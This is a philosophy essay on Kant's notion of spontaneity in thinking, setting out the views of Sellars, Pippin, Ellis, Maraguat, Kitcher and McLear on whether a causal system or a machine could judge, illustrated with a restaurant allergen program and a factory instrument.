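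This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that determinism turns people into puppets. It less clearly answers Kant's argument from the past, which isn't about compulsion. Kant could grant that the woman's past doesn't compel her and still say that it is beyond her control. Sellars would have to add that a past beyond her control doesn't undermine her freedom unless it also acts on her as a foreign cause does.

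The distinction also applies to too many systems to be a mark of freedom by itself. If a turnspit's clockwork and weight count as one system, the height of the weight a minute ago is part of the turnspit's own past, so the turnspit is not passive towards its past either.

Sellars says that we are not passive towards the past, but he also calls the computing mind passive. The two remarks are consistent if he means that the mind is passive towards the data it receives from outside but not towards its own earlier states. This distinction works well for a short stretch of thinking. It is harder to apply over a whole life, because the facts in the restaurant's memory were once data too, and so was most of what Ben knows about food.

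### Two senses of "relative"

Sellars and Kant's lectures on metaphysics both describe spontaneity that depends on something external, but they stress different kinds of dependence. In the lectures, the watch has only relative spontaneity because a craftsman fixed its inner principle, which is $P$ in the formula. Sellars mainly stresses the need for $x$, since the mind works "only in response to challenges from without".

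An ordinary computer program depends on something outside it both for its instructions and for the challenges it responds to, so the difference between the two kinds of dependence is easy to miss. Leibniz's soul, if God fixed its law, depends on something outside it only for that law. It needs no outside challenges in order to act, but its spontaneity would still be relative by the standard of the lectures.

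The opposite case would be a machine that has always existed with the same rules, which nothing outside it ever gave it, but that works only when a visitor asks it a question. Its spontaneity is relative in Sellars's sense, because it needs a visitor in order to act, but not in the sense of the lectures, because no outside cause fixed its principle. A human thinker would be in much the same position if she had somehow given herself the principles by which she judges but could use them only when her senses supplied something to judge.

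There are less fanciful ways to change one kind of dependence without changing the other. The restaurant could give its program a clock and have it check the evening's bookings at five every day. The program would then depend less on outside triggers, since no waiter would need to start it, but its rule would be as much the programmer's as before.

Dependence on a trigger seems the less serious of the two. Ben warned Anna only because he heard her order, but nobody would conclude from this that the warning wasn't his. A judge hears only the cases that other people bring, and she may still decide them independently. We would doubt her independence if we discovered that someone else had settled in advance how she would respond to every possible case.

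This worry applies in part to Sellars's description. He says that the mind's responses, "however varied", carry out "set dispositions", but he doesn't say who or what set them. A programmer may have chosen a disposition, evolution may have produced it, or the thinker may have formed it over years of practice. Kant's craftsman corresponds only to the first case, but the comparison with a computer makes it easy to assume that the other two are no different.

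### The missing purpose

Sellars thought that his thinking mechanism was not yet a person. Merritt points out how little mental life it has. It can organise what it sees into objects, but people also philosophise, make up plots for novels and wonder what to do. No incoming data requires anyone to make up a plot. A novelist may get an idea from something she overhears on a bus, but other passengers could overhear the same thing and not write anything.

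Even ordinary perception involves more than responding. Someone who has lost her keys looks at the hook by the door, then at the coat on the chair, and ignores the newspaper on the table. Kant recognised that people direct their attention in this way. Sellars answered that purpose makes one thing more relevant than another. The woman ignores the newspaper because she wants to leave the house. In his view, the *Critique of Pure Reason* assumes that the mind thinks with some purpose but leaves purposes out until late in the book.

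The restaurant's program searches for allergens rather than, say, ingredients that begin with the letter P because the restaurant doesn't want to make its guests ill. Nothing in the program corresponds to that reason. The rule would run the same way if a poisoner had written it to find out which guests he could kill. Ben, in contrast, spoke up because he didn't want Anna to be hurt.

Sellars then looked for a purpose "intrinsic to the machine" and found one in the moral law, on which a person can act for the sake of principle. This explains the word "thing" in his title, since for Kant a thing, unlike a person, can't have actions imputed to it. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant also separates two kinds of personality. Psychological personality is only the ability to be conscious of oneself as the same in different conditions, while moral personality is the freedom of a rational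 being under moral laws. A thinking mechanism might have the psychological kind, and be able to report that it added up the bill yesterday, but still not be something anyone could blame for getting it wrong.

### What Sellars believed

Philosophers disagree about whether Sellars accepted the comparison as an account of the human mind. In *Spontaneity and Cognitive Agency*, Valaris (2013) considers the idea that our judgments and beliefs express our own agency. He thinks philosophers have found this hard to explain because they assume that being an agent always means producing something. He names Sellars as a champion of the "relative spontaneity" view and argues against it.

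O’Shea replies that Sellars intended precisely the opposite, both as a reading of Kant and as his own view. On his interpretation, Sellars described the thinking mechanism without purpose and practical reason to see what remained. Sellars didn't deny that the mind has them, and he restored them in the last quarter of the address. O’Shea concedes that Sellars explained this poorly, and that relative spontaneity has some truth as a description of the mind with purpose left out.

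This possible misunderstanding has a long history. Merritt traces two opposed groups of Kant scholars to Sellars's address. One group saw in it the prospect of a functionalist reading of Kant, on which mental states are defined by their role in a system. Patricia Kitcher, the best known of this group, held that relative spontaneity is the only kind Kant can coherently claim for the understanding. The other group, which included Henry Allison, insisted on a stronger kind. Allison regarded Sellars as the functionalists' forerunner but credited him with taking spontaneity seriously.

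Maraguat reads Sellars differently from both Valaris and O'Shea. He thinks Sellars could let us call a judgment spontaneous without qualification, even absolutely spontaneous, as long as we conclude nothing from this about what kind of being makes it. On this reading, Sellars claims only that Kant leaves open the possibility of a thinking mechanism. Similarly, an accountant may treat a company as the single owner of its debts without any view about what companies ultimately are.

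The text of the address supports O'Shea's reading over Valaris's. Sellars says that the idea of the spiritual automaton is "haunting" Kant, which would be an odd word for a view Sellars was recommending. He also says explicitly that the activity of the conceptualising mind presupposes a wider context of purpose. Valaris's label is understandable, since Sellars explained the mechanism in more detail than he explained how to get from the mechanism to a person, but Valaris treats one stage of the argument as its conclusion.

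O'Shea's reading still leaves it unclear how far adding purpose takes us beyond relative spontaneity, since purposes can come from outside as easily as data can. By O'Shea's account, Sellars thought that if practical reason only served desires that nature has given us, our choices too would have only relative spontaneity. A person who acts on principle would be different, but O'Shea wants her to be a natural being with a body and an evolutionary history, so the difference would have to lie in the thought that moves her rather than in freedom from causes. Sellars ended less confidently, noting that our consciousness of ourselves as beings who can act on principle might be an illusion, and that Kant could reply only that nobody can prove it is.

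## The objection that judging is more than being caused to judge

When Ben tells Anna that she can't eat the satay, she can ask him how he knows, and she can blame him if he made it up. Nobody would treat the warning on the restaurant's screen in quite this way. A waiter who doubted it would ask who typed in the ingredients. Robert Pippin thinks that a difference of this kind rules out Sellars's thinking mechanism. His *Kant on the Spontaneity of Mind* (1987, reprinted in 1997) argues that a system whose states merely cause one another never makes a claim about anything, so a being that judges can't be such a system. According to Pippin's curriculum vitae (2025), the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* chose the article in 2013 as one of the 22 best of its first forty years.

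### Pippin's argument

Pippin starts from Kant's account of what it takes to experience something. Suppose a girl sees a ball hit a window and then sees the glass break. As Maraguat explains Pippin's reading, the same girl must be aware of both events and must put them together herself. She must also be able to become conscious of the rule by which she does so, in this case the concept of a cause. Without that ability, seeing the ball would only make her think of broken glass by association.

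The girl need not actually do this, just as the "I think" need not accompany her thoughts. A woman who believes that her boss has it in for her is thinking about her boss, but she can go on to say "I think my boss has it in for me" and wonder whether she is being unfair.

He then asks what would be missing if the girl's judgment were only an effect of causes. Let A be the ball hitting the window and B the glass breaking. Suppose these events cause the girl to represent A, to represent B, and to represent that A caused B. Pippin argues that the third representation has no intelligible connection with the other two unless she takes the A and B in it to be the events she saw, and takes it to make a claim about them. Similarly, a slip of paper reading "this broke that" may lie in a drawer with two photographs, but it isn't about the photographs until somebody takes it that way.

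The argument can be put as follows:

1. To judge that A caused B, a person must take A and B to be related in that way and must be able to decide whether they are.
2. A system that something merely pushes into a state has not taken anything to be so.
3. Causes merely push a purely causal system into each of its states.
4. So a purely causal system never judges or claims anything, even when its states match the facts.

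People do judge, so they are not purely causal systems. Maraguat's account of the argument leaves the third premise in the background, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

Pippin concedes that causes could push someone into representing one event as the cause of another, and denies only that this would be judging. He also allows that a state of a causal system might have truth conditions, meaning that the world would have to be a certain way for the state to be correct. A map has truth conditions without believing anything. Pippin extends the point to the possibility that people are causal systems even as things in themselves. Their beliefs might then match reality both as it appears and as it is in itself, but those beliefs would still not be what he calls "epistemic claims". He admits that Kant wavered on this question, but argues that Kant should not have left the possibility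 open.

Much depends on what "merely" means. If being merely pushed into a state means entering it without taking anything to be so, the second premise is true by definition, but the third assumes what Pippin has to prove. If it means only that the state has a sufficient cause, the third premise can be granted, and the argument depends on whether the second is true.

### A thermostat, a perfect instrument and a blow to the head

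Maraguat illustrates Pippin's point with a thermostat. When a room cools down, the thermostat changes state and turns on the stove. The cold caused the new state, but it doesn't follow that the new state is the thermostat's representation of the cold. If someone holds an ice cube against the thermostat on a hot day, it turns on the stove, and only the owner thinks anything has gone wrong. Maraguat's other example is a punchbag, which swings because someone has hit it. Few people would say that the bag represents the punch to itself by swinging.

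The second premise is plausible for both devices. But the thermostat may fail to judge because it is so simple, not because its responses are caused. It has one response to one condition, so nothing in it could correspond to the difference between being sure the room is cold and suspecting that it is.

A more capable device provides a harder test. Suppose an engineer fits a factory with an instrument that monitors the fuses and conveyor belts. It lights a lamp labelled "fuse" when a blown fuse stops a belt, and a lamp labelled "other cause" when a belt stops for any other reason. She has calibrated it so that it is never wrong. It separates causes from coincidences more reliably than anyone on the staff, which seems close to being able to decide whether A caused B.

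But suppose an electrician swaps the two labels. Every reading is now false, although he hasn't touched the circuits. The lamp meant that a fuse had blown only because the engineer attached that label to it. Maraguat accepts the principle behind this. He says that marks on a metal disc beside a road can represent almost anything if people give them that role, whereas a thinker must be related to the objects of its thought "by itself". The circuit behind the lamp responds to blown fuses whatever its label, but that isn't enough for judgment, since the punchbag also responds to punches.

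The instrument's perfect record doesn't show that it judges, because people can judge badly. A weather forecaster who is wrong one day in three still makes a judgment every morning.

The last case is a man who slips on ice, hits his head, and comes round convinced that his sister is in Lisbon. By coincidence, she is. Unlike the instrument, he understands what he believes, but he can't give a reason when his wife asks why he believes it. It is natural to describe him as Pippin would, by saying that the blow pushed him into a true belief and that he didn't judge anything.

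Suppose instead that he never fell, and this morning's post brought a card from his sister saying she has just moved to Lisbon. Light from the card reaches his eyes, his brain responds, and he comes to believe that she is there. This belief also has causes, and if determinism is true, it was just as inevitable as the first. The first belief is faulty because the blow would have produced it wherever his sister was. The second depends on what the card says, and he can read the card out to his wife. Sellars relied on this contrast between two sorts of cause when he distinguished being determined from being compelled. The case gives no reason to think that a judgment must lack causes.

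A belief with a bad origin can also become a judgment later. Suppose the man who fell still believes a week later that his sister is in Lisbon. He notices that he can't remember how he learned it, decides that she must have told him, and writes to her there. By now he does seem to take it to be so, though on poor grounds. If that is right, a belief is a judgment because of how the thinker holds it now, including the reasons he would give for it and what would make him abandon it. Pippin could agree, but then he can't draw his conclusion from the fact that causes produced the state. He has to show that causes could not also produce this way of holding a belief.

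### Ellis on the grounds of judgment

Ellis explains that hold by saying that to judge is to be conscious of the grounds on which one judges. In Ellis's example, a fan who judges that the Cubs will win the World Series must do so from an awareness of something that supports it, such as the quality of the pitching. It isn't enough that nobody put the idea into the fan's head. Similarly, someone who judges that a table is brown rules out, for a reason, that it isn't brown. The man with the head injury has no reason for ruling out Madrid.

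Ellis insists that this consciousness belongs to the judgment from the start. If a judgment became self-conscious only through a further judgment about its grounds, that further judgment would need another one, and so on.

Ellis then adapts an argument from Pippin against the view that a thinker's earlier states and the laws of nature necessitate what she judges. To explain her own judgment this way, the thinker must be able to think "I am caused to judge that P". But in thinking this, she is already deciding that the explanation is correct, and so using the capacity she wanted to explain.

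Ellis sees that this looks like a bad argument. A straight stick half under water looks bent to everyone, and people might likewise be unable to see their own judgments as mere effects even if that is what they are. Ellis answers by distinguishing according with a rule from acting from one. A ball that breaks a window accords with the laws of mechanics, whereas a person who judges acts from a rule she is conscious of. A causal account can list her states and add that consciousness accompanies them, but as Ellis understands the account, the causal relations between those states don't have to involve consciousness.

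This is a good objection to any theory that gives awareness no role in judging, but it is less clear that a causal theory has to do that. When a woman sees that the pavement is wet and concludes that it has rained, her awareness of the wet pavement may cause her to draw that conclusion. If she hadn't noticed the pavement, she would have had no opinion about whether it had rained. Her consciousness of her ground would then be one of the causes of her judgment, and an explanation that left it out would be incomplete even as a causal explanation.

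### From self-consciousness to absolute spontaneity

Ellis's main argument concerns where the principle of judging comes from. It rests on what Ellis calls the internality thesis. In judging that S is P, a thinker is implicitly conscious of S and P as belonging to a single whole of possible knowledge. Everything that anyone could know must fit together, like the pieces of one large puzzle, since two pieces of knowledge can't contradict each other. To judge is therefore to claim a place for something in that whole, and such a claim is meant to hold for every thinker. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

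1. A person who judges claims that things are a certain way, and not just that they are so for her.
2. If something outside her had fixed the principle by which she judges, she could claim only that she, or creatures like her, must think this way.
3. So nothing outside her fixed that principle, and her capacity to judge is absolutely spontaneous.

The second premise comes from Kant's criticism of the idea that we are born with implanted rules for judging. Someone with such a rule about causes could truthfully report that she can't help looking for a cause whenever something happens, but she would have no right to say that everything that happens has a cause.

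Ellis extends this criticism to David Hume's account of thinking as habit, and to the view that animals like us learn to connect ideas by recognising what is good for them. The most sophisticated target is the computer model, on which states $M_1$ and $M_2$ combine according to a rule to produce a judgment $M_3$, as "red" and "ball" might produce "the ball is red". In Patricia Kitcher's version, the thinker is aware of how her judgments cohere with one another. Ellis objects that this thinker is aware only of the judgments she has actually made. Kant needs an awareness of the whole that comes before any particular combination, because that awareness lets a thinker see that two things belong together.

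The second premise is the weak point because it confuses what people claim with how they became able to claim it. Suppose a boy learns long division from his teacher. When he works out that 84 divided by 7 is 12, he claims that it is 12, not that it is 12 for children from his school. He can make this claim because she taught him, but the claim isn't about her.

Ellis could reply that the boy can check the method for himself. On this view, a person whose principles all came from outside could only check some of them against others, and they would fit the world only by luck. This reply has some force, because someone who discovered that a hypnotist had given her all her opinions about wine would have good reason to distrust them. But she would distrust them because the hypnotist didn't care whether they were true. The boy's teacher is just as external, and she taught him the method because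 it gives the right answers.

The reply works better for principles that are supposed to hold without exception. Past success might explain why people expect events to have causes, but it could hardly show that every event must have one. Ellis's argument is therefore strongest for readers who agree with Kant that we know some such necessary truths. Readers who think we have only a well-tested expectation will not find it very persuasive.

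Ellis does not claim that everything in the mind is absolutely spontaneous, and accepts that a person's habit of connecting sunshine, a stone and warmth could have a purely causal basis. Ellis treats the judgment that the sun warms the stone differently, because a person who makes it claims that the things themselves are connected.

Ellis also does not deny that people need their senses. Somebody has to see or feel the stone before judging anything about it. But knowledge can rest on the senses without being determined by them, and Ellis (2019), in a doctoral dissertation, likewise distinguishes depending on the senses from being limited by them. A cook needs eggs to make an omelette, but having eggs doesn't determine what she will make. In terms of the earlier formula, Ellis can accept that the mind waits for an outside input $x$, but rejects the idea that something outside the mind fixed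 $P$.

A later paper, Ellis's *"Relative" Spontaneity and Reason's Self-Knowledge* (2022), distinguishes an innocent reading of Kant, on which reason is spontaneous because it does more than follow the senses, from a dangerous one, on which reason can produce something entirely from itself. Ellis defends the dangerous reading, without claiming that reason is self-sufficient, and thinks almost everyone has gone wrong by siding with either the "metaphysical" or the "epistemic" interpreters of Kant. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, reason examines its own claims and works out which of them are legitimate. Its determinations are "no gift", in Ellis's words, because reason determines itself by knowing why its claims hold.

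This is convincing about authority. If a student reads in a textbook that an inference is valid, she still has to judge whether the textbook is right, or at least whether to trust it, and no outside source can make that judgment entirely for her. But authority is different from origin. A supreme court has no court above it, even though its judges didn't write the constitution that created it. If Ellis means only that nothing outside reason makes its principles correct, then thinking may well be absolutely spontaneous, but so could the thinking of a creature shaped by evolution. The definition taken from Kant's watch instead requires that nothing outside the thinker fixed the principle, and reflecting on one's grounds doesn't reveal whether that is true.

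### Maraguat's reply

Maraguat agrees with Pippin about what judging involves, and finds the dispute somewhat ironic because Sellars agreed too. Sellars wrote in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* that when we call an experience a case of seeing that something is so, we not only describe the experience but also treat it as making a claim, which we endorse. Sellars would therefore not have mistaken the thermostat for a thinker. Maraguat thinks Pippin goes wrong only when he infers what sort of thing can make a judgment from how we must describe one.

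His own proposal separates the conduct of a whole system from the working of its parts. We may describe the conduct of the whole as spontaneous, without qualification, but when we analyse the parts we find efficient causes and nothing spontaneous. (He adds in a note that these are really higher and lower levels in the description of behaviour, and that he draws the line sharply for clarity.) As a rough parallel, when twelve jurors raise their hands, the jury convicts. None of the raised hands is a conviction, but nobody infers that the jury must contain another member who does the convicting.

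If Maraguat is right, Pippin's third premise fails. Causes push each part of the system into its next state, but that doesn't mean the system as a whole is merely pushed.

Judging has a purpose, because a person who judges is trying to get something right. Maraguat thinks Pippin's objection rests on the assumption that nothing made up of efficient causes could act for a purpose, and he sees no reason to accept this. Kant himself held in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) that people can't help judging the organs of a living body as if they worked towards ends, even though the laws governing them are laws of efficient causation. Maraguat asks why we shouldn't say the same about what human beings do intentionally.

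One answer is that Kant intended the idea of purpose in nature as a guide for people who study organisms. They can use it to study a heart without settling whether the heart really has a purpose. If a woman's judgments were purposive only in this sense, they would count as judgments because somebody judged them to be so, and that person's judgments would need somebody else in turn. Maraguat therefore needs it to be true that the whole system judges. He sometimes claims less than this, as when he says that attributing spontaneity to such a system may be convenient or even practically unavoidable.

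In his other reply, about unity, Maraguat points out that a computer running a logical program organises data into meaningful units that the input did not contain, even though something else sets the computer going. It therefore fits neither of the only two possibilities that Pippin's argument can seem to leave: that the thinker gives experience its unity, or that the unity is already there in what the thinker receives.

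The restaurant's program shows how far this reply goes. It combines separate entries about peanuts and Anna's allergy, and it also meets part of Pippin's demand about A and B. In the program's rule, $d$ stands for both the dish the guest orders and the dish that contains the ingredient, so the rule applies only if they are the same dish. If Anna orders the satay but only the soup contains peanuts, no warning appears. The girl at the window had to take the ball in her causal thought to be the ball she had seen, and the repeated $d$ is a mechanical counterpart of this.

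Pippin also required that the result make a claim, and the program has no obvious counterpart to that. Someone could replace the word "unsafe" with "delighted" throughout the program, and it would run exactly as before. The warning, like the lamp in the factory, gets its meaning from the people who use it. A causal system can therefore unite what it receives without claiming anything, so the reply from unity answers only half the objection.

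### Whether "taking as" could be a causal process

Henry Allison called the missing half "taking as". Ellis quotes him as saying that to judge is to take something given to the senses as something definite, and that the mind must "be conscious of what it is doing" when it does so. Suppose a scientist listed every state of Ben's brain between Anna's order and his warning. Allison and Pippin would say that the list leaves out the fact that Ben takes the satay to be dangerous for Anna.

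One argument for this view is that adding items to the list never helps. If taking were one more state of Ben's, he would also have to take that state as having something to do with the satay. The argument shows that taking can't be an extra item, but it isn't specific to causes. Ben would have the same problem if the extra state were uncaused or belonged to an immaterial soul.

Pippin and Ellis agree that taking isn't an extra item, which makes room for a causal account. Causal systems can have abilities, and the woman with the difficult boss holds her belief as her own because she is able to ascribe it to herself, give a reason for it, ask whether she is being unfair and change her mind.

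The engineer could keep improving her instrument. She could add a circuit that compares each reading with the maintenance records and withdraws it if they conflict. She could add a memory of the evidence behind each reading, and a routine that collects more evidence when two sources disagree. Finally, she could let the instrument use its conclusions to repair the machinery, for example by replacing a fuse when it concludes that the fuse has blown. Swapping the labels on the lamps would then make little difference, because the instrument uses its conclusions itself. It can decide whether A caused B in the sense that it weighs the evidence for and against and reaches the conclusion the evidence supports. Each component is still merely caused to do what it does, as an opponent may object, but it would take a further argument to show that this is true of the instrument as a whole.

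Two difficulties remain for anyone who thinks that judging is a causal process. Suppose a woman sees the wet pavement, slips on it and hits her head, and the blow leaves her convinced that it has rained. Her awareness of the wet pavement caused her belief, but she didn't judge on that ground. The awareness has to cause the belief in the right way, and it is hard to say what that way is without using words like "judge" or "take", which themselves need explaining.

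The other difficulty is explaining what makes something a mistake. Ben sometimes takes cashews for peanuts. The same laws of nature govern his brain when he is right and when he is wrong, and nothing in those laws marks either outcome as an error. When the improved instrument replaces a good fuse, we may call this a mistake only because the engineer didn't want it to happen. For the mistake to be the instrument's own, the instrument must fail by a standard that belongs to it. Its routine for withdrawing readings looks like the beginning of such a standard, but that routine can also go wrong, which raises the same question again. This problem gives Pippin's objection much of its appeal. Nobody has solved it to general satisfaction, but that doesn't prove that no causal system could judge.

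### How we describe thinkers and what they are made of

Pippin's formulations vary in strength. Maraguat notes that in *Hegel's Idealism* (1989) Pippin wrote only that thinking has a feature we cannot describe as empirically caused. This is a claim about descriptions, and Sellars could accept it. In the 1987 article, Pippin goes further and denies that people could turn out to be causal systems at any level.

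Allison's version is closer to the milder one. As Merritt reports it, he treats spontaneity as an idea under which we have to conceive of thinking if we are to regard it as correct or incorrect. This implies nothing about whether the thing that thinks lies outside the causal order. Allison (1989), in *Kant's Refutation of Materialism*, also stresses that Kant refused to derive any substantive knowledge about the thing that thinks from "I think". This counts against the 1987 article as an interpretation of Kant, because although Pippin doesn't say what a thinker is, he concludes from what judging requires that it can't be a mechanism, which is already a conclusion about its nature.

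Sellars's followers often develop the milder claim. *Transcendental Logic and True Representings* holds that to call a creature minded is to recognise that it can take part in giving and asking for reasons, not to describe it empirically. Pinkard (2006) describes Sellars's philosophy as a "two track" system in *Sellars the Post-Kantian?*. Similarly, a chess move can be both a blunder and the movement of a piece of wood by four centimetres. The physical description doesn't include the blunder, but that doesn't show that the player moved anything besides wood.

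A chess move, however, is a blunder only because people play by certain rules, just as the lamp in the factory means something only because of its label. It is harder to claim that a creature is a thinker only because others recognise it as one. If recognition were enough, the restaurant's staff could turn their program into a thinker by agreeing to argue with it. If recognition isn't enough, something about the creature must make the recognition correct. The obvious candidates are abilities, such as giving the considerations that actually moved it and changing its mind when they turn out to be false. Pippin's argument gives good reason to demand more of a thinker than true outputs, but it doesn't show that meeting the demand takes anything besides causes organised in the right way. Opponents of the argument, for their part, haven't yet specified exactly how those causes must be organised.

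## How much freedom thinking needs

A gardener sees her tomato plants drooping and judges that they need water. Kant would call her understanding spontaneous in this judgment, but his readers disagree about how much freedom that involves. Some think her understanding works as automatically as her digestion. Others think she would not be thinking at all if natural causes determined what went on in her mind.

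### Automatic processing

In 1990 Patricia Kitcher worked out in detail the kind of reading Sellars's address had suggested. She argued that synthesis, the combining of representations, consists of unconscious processes inside a person and isn't something the person does. These processes give her the abilities she needs in order to do anything. The gardener doesn't decide to treat the patches of green in front of her as a plant against a wall. She already sees a plant by the time she wonders what is wrong with it. Kitcher added that rules govern synthesis only as the law of gravity governs the planets, which can't consult the law or disobey it.

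Robert Hanna describes spontaneity of this kind as structural creativity. The understanding automatically organises unstructured data from the senses in a way that is new relative to the data. Nobody has to be free to organise them differently. This leaves room for freedom elsewhere in a person's life. The gardener could be free in deciding whether to fetch the watering can even if she recognised the plants automatically. *Freedom, Teleology, and Rational Causation* (Hanna 2009) connects Kant's accounts of free will and practical agency through his theory of purposes.

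Kant gives this reading some support when he calls synthesis the work of a "blind though indispensable function of the soul", of which we are seldom conscious. But he is talking about the imagination. He says the understanding brings this synthesis to concepts, and he doesn't call that blind. In notes from another of his lecture courses, he says it is absurd to regard thinking as a mechanism.

Even without Kant's authority, defining spontaneity as new structure is a problem, because new structure is easy to produce. A kaleidoscope turns loose beads into a symmetrical pattern, but nobody thinks it understands the beads. A defender of the processing view has to say which kind of structure matters. The natural answer is the kind that lets one representation support or contradict another. Kaleidoscope patterns don't conflict with each other, but the gardener's judgment that the plants need water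 conflicts with the judgment that somebody has just watered them.

A machine could have spontaneity of this sort, and the restaurant's allergen program already has a little of it. Some theories also hold that human perception works by computation. *More than roots* (2026) re-examines the Kantian elements in one of them, predictive processing, which holds that the brain constantly generates hypotheses about its sensory input and tries to reduce the gap between its predictions and the input it receives. When a dog runs behind a picket fence, the eyes receive only moving strips of brown, and the brain hypothesizes a dog. If that is all the spontaneity involved in perceiving a dog, a computer running the same procedure would have it too.

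### Answering for a judgment

Most recent interpreters think this leaves out what matters. John McDowell wrote in 1994 that using concepts belongs to the domain of "responsible freedom", and Matthew Boyle treats questions about Kant's cognitive spontaneity as the same questions philosophers now ask about whether people are agents in what they believe. Suppose a neighbour tells the gardener that her plants are drooping from too much water. The gardener can feel the soil and change her mind, or explain why she still thinks she is right, whereas it would make no sense to ask her to defend how she digests food.

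The argument for this reading starts from the idea that to judge is to endorse something as true. A person can judge well or badly, so others can hold her to account for her judgments. But it would be unfair to hold her to standards she had no awareness of, so she must be at least implicitly aware of the rules for judging. Even if the gardener has never studied logic, she shows some grasp of it when she finds a drooping plant standing in a puddle and gives up her belief that all drooping plants are dry. On this reading, Kant's "I think" expresses a thinker's awareness of judging under such rules.

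Some of what Kant says about belief fits this very well. He calls reflection on the grounds of one's judgments a duty nobody can escape, and in his lectures on logic he treats deliberately avoiding it as a punishable fault. Kitcher replies that the duty is an ordinary moral one. In her view, we can blame people for failing to develop their ability to reason, but not for the errors they make with it. McLear, in *On the Transcendental Freedom of the Intellect* (2020), answers with a passage in which Kant forbids having an opinion without knowing anything that connects it with the truth. Someone who ignores this requirement has no opinion at all and is only playing with her imagination, so meeting it is part of holding an opinion, whether or not morality also demands it.

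The claim that all judging is endorsing is more doubtful. Kant defines judgment mostly in terms of a certain unity of representations, and his definitions don't include responsibility. He also allows what he calls problematic judgments, which a person can make without accepting them, even while knowing they are false. The gardener makes one when she considers the possibility that a fungus has attacked the plants, in order to rule it out. Kant treats holding something true as a separate topic, near the end of the *Critique of Pure Reason*. If judging were always endorsing, he would have had reason to discuss it hundreds of pages earlier. A supporter of the responsibility reading could instead claim that thinkers are answerable only for the judgments they accept. But then answerability can't be what makes the understanding spontaneous in general, since thinkers also use the understanding in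 thoughts they only consider.

Another worry is that people can't choose what to believe. The gardener can't decide to believe that her tomatoes are thriving just because the thought would cheer her up. Kant agreed, and observed that if the will could act directly on our convictions, we would constantly invent happy fictions for ourselves. A person can influence her beliefs only indirectly, by starting or stopping an inquiry and by directing her attention. Kant's example is a suitor who could marry well if he could overlook a wart on his beloved's face. This indirect control seems enough for a good deal of responsibility. If the gardener never checks the soil, her neighbour can fairly criticise the belief she ends up with, although she didn't choose it. Valaris would go further and deny that being an agent in one's beliefs means producing them.

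The idea of answerability places no requirement on what an answerable thinker is made of. Those who favour this reading usually deny that causal science can explain the understanding, but they need a separate argument for that. A machine that could recognise a good objection to its judgment, and give up the judgment because of it, would at least be a candidate for an answerable thinker.

### Working towards an end

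Brink (2022), in *Spontaneity and Teleology in Kant's Theory of Apperception*, denies that the understanding is either a mechanism or free. On this view, the understanding works towards an end, so no mechanical explanation can account for it, but it doesn't follow that the thinker is responsible for how it works. Kitcher's opponents, by contrast, tend to assume that if the understanding isn't a mechanism, it must be free.

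The case for this depends on a theory of powers that Kant took over from Wolff and his followers. A thing changes either because something else acts on it or because of an inner principle of its own. Kant thought that matter changes only in the first way. A stone lies still until something moves it, and we explain its motion mechanically by naming what moved it. When a change comes wholly from an inner principle, there is no outside cause to name, but we can still explain the change by its purpose, showing how it helps the thing to be what it is by nature. The understanding, as a spontaneous power, acts from an inner principle. Its purpose is to make what the senses provide intelligible by giving it the unity without which nobody could think it.

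None of this requires the understanding to know what it is doing. A bee builds a honeycomb without knowing what it is for, and a beekeeper who finds a crooked one doesn't blame the bee. Similarly, the gardener never set herself the goal of making sense of what she sees, and she can't give it up. If she tried to see her tomato plants as meaningless patches of colour, she would almost certainly fail.

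Kant does write about the mind in this way. He says in the *Critique of Practical Reason* that every power of the mind has an interest, and in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* that the understanding has an end that is necessary for it and that it needs lawful unity. These remarks may carry weight even though, in the latter book, he treats purposes in nature as a guide for studying organisms and insists that biologists look for mechanical explanations as well. That restriction concerns organisms, which are material. It need not apply to the mind, which Kant thought was not an object in space and so not something mechanics could explain.

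Kant's watch is another problem for the argument. Its spring is an inner principle, yet a watchmaker can explain every movement of the hands mechanically, so an inner principle doesn't put a system beyond mechanical explanation. One could reply that the spring is inner only relative to the case. Inside the case, the spring pushes a wheel and the wheel pushes the next one, so each part moves because something else acts on it. That is fair, but to show that the understanding is different, one would then have to show that it has no parts that act on one another. Sellars's point was that a thinker can't tell whether it has such parts from her awareness of her own thinking.

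Kant explained why a watch falls short of a living thing. One wheel can move another but can't make another, and a broken watch doesn't repair itself, whereas a tree grows new leaves. A machine that maintained itself and rebuilt its worn parts would be closer to the tree. The teleological reading also requires the machine to have an end of its own. Kant's premise that a thinking mind can't be matter rules this out for every machine, but if we drop that premise, the reading gives no reason why only something immaterial could have an end.

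### Freedom from natural causes

McLear defends the most demanding reading of Kant. Kant's readers generally agree that he thought determinism would destroy morality if it were the whole truth about us. McLear argues that Kant thought it would destroy thinking too. We would lose everything that separates a reasoner from a turnspit, including the ability to form a concept or draw a conclusion.

The argument rests on an account of control, according to which a person controls what she does if the thing that determines it is not independent of the ability she is using. Hearing a door slam fails this test, because the slam determines what she hears and would have been the same if nobody had been able to hear. Suppose the gardener reasons that if the soil is dry the plants need water, finds that the soil is dry, and concludes that they need water. Her recognition that the premises support this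 conclusion determines it. That recognition is already an exercise of her ability to reason, so the conclusion is under her control, even if she couldn't have reached a different one. Kant thought that God is perfectly free although he can't act otherwise than he does.

McLear connects this account with Kant's claim that each power of the mind has laws that make it the power it is:

1. The laws of the intellect, which include the laws of logic, determine what the intellect does.
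2. The laws of the intellect are not the natural laws by which earlier events bring about later ones.
3. If such natural laws ultimately determine a step from one mental state to the next, the laws of the intellect do not determine it.
4. So if natural laws ultimately determine a step, it is not a step in thinking.

This would explain why Kant was not satisfied with causes inside the mind. A cause in time has its effect partly because of when it occurs, but logic does not depend on when anything occurs. Even an earlier thought would be a foreign influence on reasoning if it worked simply as an earlier event.

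Kant comes closest to making this argument in a 1783 review of a book on ethics by Johann Heinrich Schulz, who believed that everything people do is necessary. Kant replied that such a fatalist assumes, "in the depths of his soul", that his understanding can judge on objective grounds, and so admits the freedom to think when he argues for fatalism. Kant might mean only that if fatalism were right, the fatalist's beliefs could be true only by luck. McLear takes him to mean something stronger, that the fatalist couldn't even give an argument.

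Kitcher objects that a free act, as Kant defines it, makes a new beginning. If the gardener's conclusion were a new beginning, it would have no connection with her premises and would be just a guess. McLear answers that the new beginning comes earlier, when the gardener takes the premises as her basis for the conclusion, so the conclusion still depends on them.

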